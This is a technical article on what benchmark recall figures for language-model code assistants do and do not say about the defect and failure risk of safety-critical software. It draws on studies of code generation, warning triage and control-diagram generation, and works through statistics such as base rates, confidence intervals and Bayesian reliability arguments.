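# Language-model code assistance for critical systems: what benchmark recall says about production risk

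## Recall, precision and the use of language models in critical software

Engineers call software critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or do serious environmental or economic damage. The code that controls a car's brakes or a chemical plant's shutdown system is critical. The standard cautionary case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty control software killed several patients in 1985 and 1986.

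Developers now use language models to help build critical software. A code assistant is a language model, working alone or as an agent with tools, that writes, changes, reviews or checks code. Studies of code assistants often lead with recall, which is the share of the things an assistant should have found or produced that it actually did. Recall doesn't account for false warnings, so a tool with 95% recall can still be wrong in 98% of the warnings it gives.

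### Three jobs for an assistant

One job for language models is generating code. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes an assistant for automotive C and C++ that Amazon Web Services built with the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. A developer gives the model a function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs), its documentation and its requirements, and the model writes the body. One example is a function that validates engine parameters, marked ASIL-D, the strictest safety grade for road vehicles. It is required to check that engine speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The correct body first rejects null pointers, then returns an error code if the speed is out of range. The study used Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

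Assistants also look for defects in code that people have already written. In September 2025 the security company AISLE reported a flaw in CryptoLib, a NASA library that protects communication between spacecraft and the ground. According to AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*, its AI analyser followed configuration values through several files and found that login code handed them to the operating system's command shell unchecked. The flaw had survived three years of review, testing and refactoring. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the library's maintainers accepted the report and released a fix within days. (The headline of Space.com's story, *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew*, credits AI with the fix as well. By AISLE's own timeline, a human maintainer wrote it.)

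The remaining job is sorting the warnings of other tools. Static analysers, which check source code for possible bugs without running it, miss many real bugs and also raise many false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists false alarms among the main reasons developers ignore or abandon these tools, so researchers now ask language models to filter them out. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this at the Chinese technology company Tencent on 433 warnings from its in-house analyser, which human reviewers had already classified as 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms. The code ran Tencent's advertising business, so no lives depended on it, but makers of critical software also have many such warnings to sort.

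### Counting hits and misses

The vocabulary comes from document search. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) lists what a test needs: a collection of documents, a set of questions, and a judgement on whether each document is relevant to each question. For code assistants, functions or warnings take the place of documents. The list of known correct answers is the reference set, which many papers call the "gold standard" or "ground truth".

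Suppose an assistant examines a million functions, of which 1,000 contain a defect. It flags 95% of the defective functions and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 correct findings | 49,950 false alarms | 50,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 misses | 949,050 correctly passed | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

A miss is an item that the assistant should have found or produced and didn't. A false alarm is a warning about something that is fine. Three ratios follow:

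- Recall = correct findings ÷ (correct findings + misses) = 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95%
- Precision = correct findings ÷ everything flagged = 950 ÷ 50,900 = 1.9%
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all sound functions = 49,950 ÷ 999,000 = 5%

Recall uses only the "Defective" column. Whatever the assistant does to the 999,000 sound functions, its recall stays the same.

Researchers use the phrase "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Some mean the false-alarm rate defined above, which is 5% in the table. Du and colleagues mean the share of warnings that are false, which is one minus the analyser's precision. That share is 98% in the table and 76% in their data.

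Without a reference set, users cannot tell what a tool has missed. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, describes an evaluation of a large document-search system in daily use. The searchers believed they were retrieving over 75% of the relevant documents, but statistical sampling and blind judging put the true figure below 20%. Users of a code assistant are in the same position, since they see what it reports but not what it missed. Some kinds of critical software do not yet have a reference set. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), which applies a language model to self-driving software, notes that the field has no annotated codebase with confirmed weaknesses to measure against.

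Reference sets that do exist are often incomplete. In the large search-engine trials run by NIST, the US standards institute, assessors judged only documents that at least one competing system had ranked near the top. Relevant documents that every system missed were not counted, so they couldn't lower any system's recall. Software benchmarks likewise omit defects that no tool or reviewer has noticed.

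### What recall means in each job

A defect finder's recall is the share of known defects that it reports. The CryptoLib discovery is impressive, but it doesn't establish the analyser's recall, because nobody knows how many other flaws the analyser missed in the same library.

For a code generator, recall is the share of required elements that appear in its output. The engine function cites two requirements, so a body that implements only one has a recall of 50%. Code can contain every required element and still not work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hold in *InCoder-32B* that industrial code can be shown to be correct only by running it in the environment where it will be deployed. Embedded firmware has to boot on its microcontroller and talk to the hardware around it, and its bugs often come from a wrongly configured register or clashing interrupt priorities, which a checklist of required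 elements would not catch.

Studies of code generation often report measures other than recall, and neither of the two results below can be converted into it. Zinovyeva and colleagues counted violations of coding patterns. On C code, Qwen3-32B with the rules in its prompt averaged 1.22 violations per function, against 2.45 for AUMOVIO's own production code. The lower count does not necessarily mean better code, because the checkers favor code with a null check in every function, and human engineers leave the check out when they know the caller has already made it. The team did not compile or unit-test the generated functions. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) counted attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024, needed an average of 16.3 rounds over three runs to write an adaptive cruise control function that passed compilation, style checks and unit tests.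 In a simulator, the resulting code kept its distance from the car in front.

For an assistant that sorts warnings, recall is the share of real warnings that it keeps. A miss is serious because the assistant discards a bug that the analyser had already caught. At Tencent, the hybrid method with the highest recall gave Claude Opus 4 (2025) the results of static analysis. It removed 94% of the false alarms and kept 88% of the real bugs, discarding about 13 of 105.

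A more cautious design gives up some of the savings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system in which the language model only builds a small test program around the suspicious code, and conventional program analysis decides whether the reported error can occur. On 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real, EVIDENT removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on which of four models it used, and discarded no real bugs. When the language model made the final decision instead, some real bugs were discarded. The cautious design seems better for a critical system, though 40 real bugs is a small sample.

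A sorter's recall is measured only on the bugs that the analyser flagged. If an analyser catches half the bugs in a product and the sorter keeps 88% of those, their combined recall is 44%.

### Why most of the warnings can be wrong

In the example of a million functions, the assistant has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags only 5% of the sound functions, yet only about 2% of its warnings are right. A developer working through them would read about 53 false alarms for every real defect. The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of functions that are defective. Only one function in 1,000 is defective, so 5% of the sound functions far outnumber all the defective ones.

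People reliably misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct when the condition being tested for is rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then applies the same reasoning to software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. If 20 records in a million are suspicious, a detector that catches all of them must raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He concludes that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be.

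The same holds for the million functions. Raising recall from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. With recall still at 95%, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% makes nearly half the warnings correct.

The base rate also explains how one tool can look superb in a paper and hopeless at work. On a test set with equal numbers of defective and sound functions, this assistant would have a precision of 95%. With one defective function in ten, precision would be 68%. Nothing about the tool has changed. (One in 1,000 is an illustration here. The true rate differs between codebases, and usually nobody knows it.)

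Perfect recall is easy to achieve. A tool that flags every function finds all 1,000 defects, but its precision is 0.1% and the developer learns nothing from it. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a tool that flags no functions is right about 99.9% of them. For example, LineVul, an older machine-learning detector that Du and colleagues included for comparison, scored 76% accuracy at Tencent by calling every warning false, which meant its recall was zero.

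When the Tencent researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to reason step by step about each warning, without help from static analysis, it kept 94% of the real bugs, a higher recall than the hybrid method's 88%. But it removed only a quarter of the false alarms, and its precision was 29%, compared with 24% if every warning had been kept. At Tencent's estimate of 10 to 20 minutes per warning, reviewers would spend 41 to 82 hours on the remaining false alarms, against three to seven hours with the hybrid method, and would see six or seven more real bugs. An advertising business would probably not accept that much extra review for so few bugs, but a maker of braking systems might well, and should at least see both recall and precision before choosing.

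Some detectors raise few false alarms but miss many defects. In *CyberLLM* (2026), adding a language model to a rule-based detector for automotive code raised recall from 34% to about 70%, with no false alarms on the defect-free code in the test. The combined detector still missed about 30% of the defects, many of them race conditions, off-by-one errors and null-pointer faults.

### How a curated benchmark is made

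Researchers make a curated benchmark by collecting past cases whose answers people have already settled, discarding the unclear ones, and using the rest as a fixed reference set. Du and colleagues took Tencent's reviewed warnings from September 2024 to June 2025, kept the three most frequent bug types, and removed duplicates, deprecated code, records with missing context and cases that reviewers couldn't resolve. The remaining 433 are curated cases, meaning test cases that people selected, cleaned or wrote for an evaluation.

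There are good reasons for each of those steps, but together they reduce the share of warnings that are false from over 90% to 76%. If the hybrid method still kept 88% of real bugs and removed 94% of false alarms when 90% of warnings were false, its precision would drop from 83% to about 62%. It might not keep those rates, since records with missing context are presumably harder to judge. Zinovyeva and colleagues filtered in a similar direction when they kept only functions whose documentation was complete enough to specify the behaviour, which excludes much of the code in old codebases.

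### Defects, failures and harm

Recall on a test set, the number of residual defects (those still in the product after all checks), the number of failures per hour of operation, and harm are four different quantities. Reading "finds 95% of defects" as "95% safer" confuses them, even if the recall figure is sound and the precision tolerable.

Recall is a proportion, so it doesn't determine how many defects remain. Catching 95% leaves one defect if the product started with 20, and 100 if it started with 2,000. A long list of findings doesn't establish whether the product started with few defects or many. *New Directions*, a critique of methods for predicting defects, concludes that the defects discovered before release provide, on their own, no information about how many will turn up afterwards.

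*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault (a defect, when it is in the code) from an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure, which is a departure from correct service that the system's users could observe. Suppose the assistant typed 60,000 instead of the required 6,000 as the upper speed limit in the engine function. The defect is dormant as long as the engine stays below 6,000 revolutions. Above that, the function marks a bad reading as valid, and the system contains an error. The error leads to a failure if the controller acts on the reading and the engine misbehaves, but not if another component discards the reading first.

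How often failures happen therefore depends on how often the product meets the inputs that wake its defects. *Software Reliability Theory* defines reliability as the probability of running without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Recall has no time in it and no environment. A product with one residual defect in a loop that runs every millisecond may fail daily, while another with 50 defects in code for rare conditions may run for years. (Putting an upper limit on a failure rate takes operating hours and statistics, not a benchmark.)

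A software failure doesn't always cause harm. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can therefore be safe but unreliable, like a signalling system that halts every train at the slightest doubt. The CryptoLib flaw was a serious defect for three years, yet AISLE knew of no case of exploitation, partly because an attacker would first have needed local access to the system. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) maps 482 paths in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, by which outside input can reach a safety-relevant output. A defect on one of those paths deserves urgent attention, but reading the source code alone can't establish that the path is ever taken in a running vehicle,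 or that anything dangerous follows.

Software can also cause harm without any coding defect. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when software correctly implements a specification that is wrong. If the requirement itself had given the wrong range of engine speeds, a flawless assistant would have implemented that range, and a checker with 100% recall against the requirement would have reported no defects.

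## What statistics allow one to infer from a recall figure

Suppose a code assistant finds 57 of the 60 known defects in a reference set. Its recall on that set is exactly 95%, but a buyer wants to know its recall on defects that nobody has found yet, and 60 cases allow only a rough estimate of that.

### Sampling error

If an assistant finds 57 of 60 defects, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall is roughly 86% to 99%. By convention, this interval excludes recall values that would give a result of 57 or more, or of 57 or fewer, less than 2.5% of the time. An assistant with a true recall of 86% would reach 57 or more by chance about 2.4% of the time, and one with a true recall of 99% would find 57 or fewer about 2.2% of the time. The assistant might therefore miss as many as one defect in seven or as few as one in a hundred.

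Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. Finding 570 of 600 gives an interval of about 93% to 97%, a little under a third as wide as a sample of 60 would give at the same recall. Real studies often have samples closer to 60 than to 600. At Tencent, the hybrid method with Claude Opus 4 (2025) kept about 92 of 105 real bugs, or 88%, with an interval of about 80% to 93%.

Asking the same model to reason step by step kept 94% of the bugs, with an interval of about 88% to 98%. This interval overlaps the hybrid's, but the overlap doesn't settle which method has the higher recall. Both methods sorted the same bugs, so the comparison depends on the bugs on which they disagreed. If the step-by-step method kept seven bugs that the hybrid discarded, and the hybrid kept none that the step-by-step method discarded, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time. If the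 two methods had no misses in common, the disagreements would split 13 to 6, and chance would produce a gap of seven or more about a sixth of the time.

A perfect score also has a confidence interval. If the true recall is 99%, the probability of getting through *n* independent cases without a miss is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99% therefore takes 299 independent cases with no misses, or 473 with one miss. For a recall of 99.9%, it takes 2,995 cases with no misses. As an approximation, *n* cases without a miss rule out miss rates above 3/*n*. EVIDENT, the cautious warning sorter, discarded none of 40 real bugs, which shows a recall of at least about 93%.

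These calculations account only for sampling error. They assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the assistant will meet at work, but curated cases aren't. Herd and Heinemann (2026) address this problem explicitly in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, using the example of a simulated driving function that has to spot traffic cones around roadworks. The detector, a YOLOv8 vision model, found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 94.8% and 96.4%, and their own formula leaves an uncertainty of only 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then add more uncertainty to allow for how little they know about the quality of the dataset, and they have to choose the amount by judgement because no formula gives it. If the benchmark merely has the wrong mix of easy and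 hard cases, reweighting the scores by difficulty can correct part of the error.

### Clustered cases

The 299 cases have to be independent, and defects from the same file often aren't. A single error about how a source file handles locking may cause an assistant to miss five defects in that file. Those five misses carry less information than five misses in unrelated files.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of items per case and *r* is the correlation between results for items in the same case. *r* is 0 when results within a case are no more alike than results from different cases, and 1 when the assistant always finds either everything in a case or nothing.

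A benchmark with 200 items, ten in each of 20 cases, and a within-case correlation of 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Its effective sample is therefore 200 / 3.7, or about 54. If the assistant found 190 of the 200 items, a calculation that ignored the clustering would give an interval of about 91% to 98%. With the effective sample of 54, the interval is about 85% to 99%, slightly worse than the 60 independent cases above. Showing a recall of 99% on items clustered like these would take roughly 1,100 items without a miss.

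Repeated runs create the same problem. Running a model five times on 60 cases produces 300 results but still covers only 60 problems. The extra runs show how much the model's answers vary between attempts, but provide no information about cases the benchmark left out.

Estimating *r* requires the results for each case. If only the total is available, the cautious choice is to use the number of cases, 20 in this example, as the sample size.

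### Pooled and per-case averages

Clustering also makes "average recall" ambiguous. Suppose the assistant finds 99 of 100 items in one case and two of four in another. Pooling the items gives a recall of 101 out of 104, or 97%, while averaging the recall of the two cases, 99% and 50%, gives 74.5%.

Both figures are correct. The pooled average estimates the chance that the assistant finds an item picked at random, and the large case almost entirely determines it. The per-case average estimates the share of items the assistant will find in a case picked at random, but it is imprecise here because half of it rests on four items. If a paper doesn't specify which average it reports, readers have to guess between figures that differ here by more than 20 points.

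For generated code, the share of cases with no misses may matter more than either average. If a function has 20 required elements and the assistant independently produces each with a probability of 95%, only 36% of such functions will be complete. If the misses cluster, more functions will be complete, because the same number of misses falls in fewer functions.

### Estimating the defects that remain

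The expected number of residual defects is *D*(1 − *R*), where *D* is the number of defects before the check and *R* is the recall. On a benchmark, *D* is the number of defects in the reference set, but in production nobody knows *D*.

One way around this is to estimate *D* from the findings. If an assistant with 95% recall reports 95 defects and reviewers confirm them all, *D* should be 95 ÷ 0.95 = 100, which leaves five undetected. But the 95% was measured on a benchmark. If the benchmark had 60 cases, the confidence interval for recall is 86% to 99%, so between one and 15 defects could remain. If recall on this codebase is really 70%, about 41 remain, and the developers couldn't tell from the 95 findings.

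Capture-recapture estimates *D* without using a benchmark score. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. With software, two reviewers search the same code separately. Suppose the first finds 40 defects and the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, which suggests a recall of 80%. If 40 defects are 80% of the total, the total is 50. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, here 40 × 30 ÷ 24. Together the reviewers found 46 different defects, so about four remain. The standard error is just under three defects, so a total of 55 is also plausible.

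The estimate depends on the two searches being independent, and shared blind spots break that condition. Imagine that the code contains another 30 defects, perhaps timing faults, of a kind that neither reviewer can recognise. The lists don't change, so the estimate is still 50. The real total is 80, and 34 defects remain instead of four. A milder version occurs whenever some defects are easier than others for both reviewers, since the easy ones swell the overlap and pull the estimate down. Two runs of the same model would therefore be a poor pair of reviewers. (Correlated misses do similar damage when one check is supposed to catch what another let through.)

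The formula can also overestimate the number of defects. If one tool specialises in memory errors and the other in arithmetic errors, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high, which is less worrying for a critical system than an estimate that is too low.

### Weighting by severity

Recall counts every defect equally. Suppose a product has 90 minor defects and ten that could injure someone, and the assistant finds 89 of the minor ones and six of the dangerous ones. Its overall recall is 95%, but its recall on the dangerous defects is 60%. Because there are only ten of those, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

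Severity weighting combines recall on minor and dangerous defects into one number. If a dangerous defect counts ten times as much as a minor one, the weighted recall is (89 + 60) ÷ (90 + 100), or 78%. If it counts a hundred times as much, the weighted recall is 63%. Because the choice of weights can change the score by 15 points, evaluators should fix them before seeing any results. It seems better still to report recall on the dangerous defects separately, with its interval, because a weighted average hides how few of them there were.

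### Why recall does not convert into a failure rate

Defects differ greatly in how often they cause failures, as well as in how severe those failures are. The classic evidence is Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) summarises its finding as a small proportion of latent faults causing most of the failures in operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

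The evidence is old and scarce. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, calls Adams's data set tiny, though it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. In a 1982 experiment for NASA, *Software reliability*, Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs and also found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.11 to 0.0026 over the first three stages of bug removal. Three stages later it was still 0.0008.

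In an invented example, a product has 100 defects. Two of them each cause one failure per 1,000 hours, and the other 98 each cause one per 10 million hours. Before any check, the product fails about 2,010 times per million hours.

| Defects the assistant finds | Recall | Failures per million hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both frequent ones and 93 rare ones | 95% | 0.5 |
| One frequent one and 94 rare ones | 95% | 1,000 |
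| Only the two frequent ones | 2% | 10 |

Two assistants with the same recall of 95% can reduce the failure rate by very different factors, such as 4,000 and two, depending on which defects they miss. An assistant with a recall of 2% can even leave a failure rate a hundred times lower than one of the 95% assistants does. Calculating a failure rate from recall requires knowing how often each missed defect causes a failure in use, and nobody could know that without having already found the defects.

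A part of a product may be reliable in operation even if testers found many defects in it. Fenton and Neil describe a case study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. A likely explanation is that testers had worked hardest on those modules, though the study had no data on testing effort.

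Safety engineers have long known about this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development figures such as the defect detection rate, on the grounds that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Adams's result suggests that most defects hardly matter, which is roughly right for ordinary software. Adams advised typical customers not to bother installing fixes in advance for most defects that turn up late in a product's life. In critical software, though, even very rare failures can matter. Littlewood and Strigini give the usual requirement for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years does so about once in 44 million hours. If it could bring down an aircraft, its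 failure rate would be more than 20 times the limit, even though the average tester would never see it.

### Measuring the failure rate directly

If recall can't supply a failure rate, one can instead run the software and count failures. The arithmetic is similar to that of the 299 cases. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 5%, so λ*T* must be at least 3.0. For a rate of one in 10,000 hours, that takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with ten copies running side by side. For a rate of one in a billion hours, it takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years with a thousand copies.

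In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined possible ways around this problem. They set a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

They then tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures seen so far as engineers fix bugs one by one. For the six programs in Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years by the models' estimates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such methods give diminishing returns because frequent faults show up first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the product less. In one command-and-control system, testers had tested for 22 times the current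 mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th.

Software that acts rarely is a partial exception. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that handles one input a day could reach the same target in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this case. The exception doesn't apply to a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

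Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits, but add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges each output is correct. They also say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it, and reject a common reading of their earlier paper that it is fixed at around one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Even so, requirements have been set ahead of the evidence. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the figure for a later proposed reactor was once in a billion.

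### Conservative Bayesian inference

The figure of 3 billion hours applies when the assessor starts with no other evidence. In practice an assessor knows something about the design, the developers and the checks they ran. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the test results.

How much this helps depends on the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) model an assessor who starts in complete ignorance. After the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the assessor's probability that it will survive another *t* hours is *t*₀ ÷ (*t* + *t*₀). A thousand hours without failure give a 99% chance of surviving the next ten, but only an even chance of surviving the next thousand. A stronger prior belief gives a stronger conclusion, and at very low failure rates the conclusion depends almost entirely on that belief. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants a median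 time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before testing begins.

A good track record justifies less prior confidence in the next product than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier products, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the probability is 92%. The same formula would apply to a code assistant with ten flawless projects, provided the eleventh project resembled them and the assistant were still the same model.

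Conservative Bayesian inference addresses the objection that assessors can get any answer they like by choosing a convenient prior. The assessor commits only to a few beliefs that the evidence can support. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it, the assessor then uses the most pessimistic result from every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

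In a simple case, an assessor wants to claim that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. The assessor is 90% sure that the system has no faults and so will never fail, but has no view on how often it fails if it does have faults. The most pessimistic assumption is that a faulty system's failure rate is just above the limit, because testing is least likely to expose a system that is only slightly too unreliable. After *T* failure-free hours at the limiting rate λ, confidence in the claim is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λ*T*)). It reaches 95% when λ*T* is about 0.75, or after 750 million hours. That is a quarter of the 3 billion hours needed without the prior belief, but still far too long to test a product before it enters service. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, the same belief cuts the test from about 30,000 failure-free demands to 7,500, which could well be feasible. The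 method is most useful for moderate claims like this one.

This inference holds only if the tests follow the operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use), the software doesn't change afterwards, and the testers notice every failure. The simple version also treats tests as independent, which brings back the clustering problem. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation, using a nuclear protection system as their example. They find that assuming independence can make the result extremely optimistic, because correlated tests can easily all succeed even when the software fails far too often. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad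 (2025) derive the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future.

The hardest condition to meet is the 90%, which needs evidence of its own. Recall could provide some limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that practices for finding and removing bugs are evidence that software may be free of faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. If a product starts with *D* defects and a check finds each one independently with probability *R*, the chance that none remain is *R* to the power *D*, assuming that the fixes introduce no new defects. With two defects and a recall of 95%, that chance is 90%. With 100 defects, it is 0.6%. Reaching 90% with 100 defects would take a recall of 99.9%, and to demonstrate that recall, the assistant would first have to find the defect in every one of those 2,995 independent cases.

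## Evaluations on curated industrial cases

Several studies report scores above 90% for code assistants on industrial cases that researchers selected, cleaned or wrote. One of the highest comes from ABB, a large supplier of control systems for power plants, refineries and steel mills. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tool made 98.6% of the required control-strategy connections correctly.

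### Control diagrams from plant descriptions

Control engineers program a plant from a control narrative, a prose document of five to more than 500 pages. One narrative, for a fertiliser plant, allows acid to flow into a reactor only while the reactor's level is between 20% and 90%. The engineer takes a block for the level sensor from a library of tested components, enters 20 and 90 as its alarm settings, and connects it so that either alarm stops the acid. Engineers call this an interlock, because the state of one device prevents another from operating. The finished program is a diagram of blocks and connections.

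Spec2Control splits the narrative into sections and processes each one with a series of prompts to GPT-5 (2025). The model picks the necessary blocks and a control strategy, a standard pattern such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio. It then places and connects the blocks and adds settings, interlocks and alarms. Ordinary code turns the result into a diagram.

ABB's customers keep their narratives confidential, so the researchers had a language model write ten new ones, seven from textbook passages and three from plant drawings. Experienced control engineers checked them. The ten narratives have 65 sections, on subjects from a refinery's distillation unit to a sewage works. The researchers also wrote a library of 13 blocks, simpler than ABB's commercial ones, and a reference diagram for each section. Experts reviewed the diagrams.

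| Item | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Control strategy | 65 of 65 | 100% |
| Blocks for the strategy | all but one | 99.6% |
| Connections for the strategy | 204 of 207 | 98.6% |
| Alarm settings | 168 of 173 | 97.1% |

The connection figures don't quite agree with the text. A score of 98.6% with 204 correct connections implies that 207 were required and three were missed, but Koziolek and colleagues describe only two errors. GPT-5 made a wrong connection to a ratio controller and routed a valve's feedback signal to the wrong place. Two misses would give a score of 99.0%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

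How the errors are spread across sections matters more. Two sections have a connection error, four have an alarm error, and one lacks the block for a control valve, so at least seven of the 65 sections (11%) contain an error in something the researchers scored. Three of the seven belong to the same paper mill, so the sections are probably not independent, and the true rate is more uncertain than it would be with 65 independent cases.

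### What the 98.6% leaves out

Koziolek and colleagues scored only the connections that belong to the control strategy, about three per section. The reference diagrams have up to 68 connections each, and the one for the fertiliser reactor has 32. Many of the unscored connections belong to "glue logic", the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic that join the main blocks and carry many of the interlocks. The researchers left it out because engineers can write the same logic in many valid ways, so a generated version would match the reference exactly only by chance. That is a good reason not to compare the diagrams line by line, but leaving out the glue logic means the 98.6% provides no evidence about most of the logic that stops the acid.

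The team checked some of this logic by hand. They found that GPT-5 had turned sentences about interlocks into correct Boolean expressions and, as a control engineer would, had added blocks that the narrative only implied. They also found that the small library made some safety features, such as a permitted operating range, hard to build. In those cases GPT-5 either devised its own logic or omitted the feature. Omitting a safety feature is a serious error, but none of the four scores covers it.

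Other choices probably raised the scores too. Engineers had reviewed the narratives before the test, whereas customers' documents are often incomplete or inconsistent. A script also flagged several blocks that differed from the reference. The researchers, who were judging their own tool, accepted all but one as valid readings of an ambiguous narrative, though they may well have been right.

ABB also tried Spec2Control on real projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works. Koziolek and colleagues report the same quality there for self-contained passages with a single strategy and no step-by-step sequences, but they give no figures. Sequences such as plant start-up and shutdown were outside the tool's scope.

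### Review time and the safety argument

The study's other main result is a 94% to 96% saving in human labour. It compares estimated times of five minutes for fixing syntax errors in a generated diagram and 86 to 128 minutes for drawing one by hand. It excludes the time an engineer needs to check that the diagram does what the narrative requires, on the grounds that hand-drawn diagrams need the same check. The researchers put this semantic review at a median of 42.8 minutes per section, and at nearly two hours for the most complex one.

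Adding 42.8 minutes to both sides reduces the saving to between 63% and 72%. That would still save a lot of labour for about 63 cents per section in model fees. But the times are rough estimates. For example, the review time assumes one minute per connection, and the drawing time is set at two or three times the review time.

Koziolek and colleagues base their safety argument on how Spec2Control works rather than on the 98.6%. It builds diagrams from blocks that engineers have already tested extensively, so GPT-5 never has to write the algorithm that regulates a valve. GPT-5 can only place blocks, connect them, set their parameters and write glue logic, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong than writing a program from scratch. Plants also simulate new control logic before using it, put it through factory acceptance tests and monitor it in operation, whoever wrote it.

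This argument is reasonable, and tested blocks do rule out some kinds of error. But a tested block with the wrong alarm setting can still let a tank overflow, and the errors GPT-5 made were wrong settings and connections. Catching those depends on the later tests, which the study didn't include. The researchers inspected the diagrams but did not run them against simulated sensors and valves.

### Recall among warnings that a tool has already raised

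The meaning of LLM4PFA's 93% recall also depends on what it is a percentage of. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4PFA, which sorts the warnings of static analysers and is designed to recognise those about things that can't happen. A null-pointer warning, for instance, means that an empty pointer might reach a line of code that tries to use it. LLM4PFA follows the route to that line one function at a time. It collects the conditions that must hold for the program to stay on the route, and a language model works out which values the variables could have. The model then translates the conditions and possible values into constraints for a conventional solver. If no values satisfy the constraints, the route is impossible and LLM4PFA discards the warning.

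The researchers ran three analysers on the Linux kernel and two other large open-source projects. They took up to 100 warnings from each analyser on each project and had experienced programmers label them. Of the 364 warnings, 45 were real bugs. LLM4PFA, using GPT-4o-mini (2024), kept 42 of these, a recall of 93% with an interval of about 82% to 99%. As with any tool that sorts warnings, this recall doesn't account for bugs the analysers missed.

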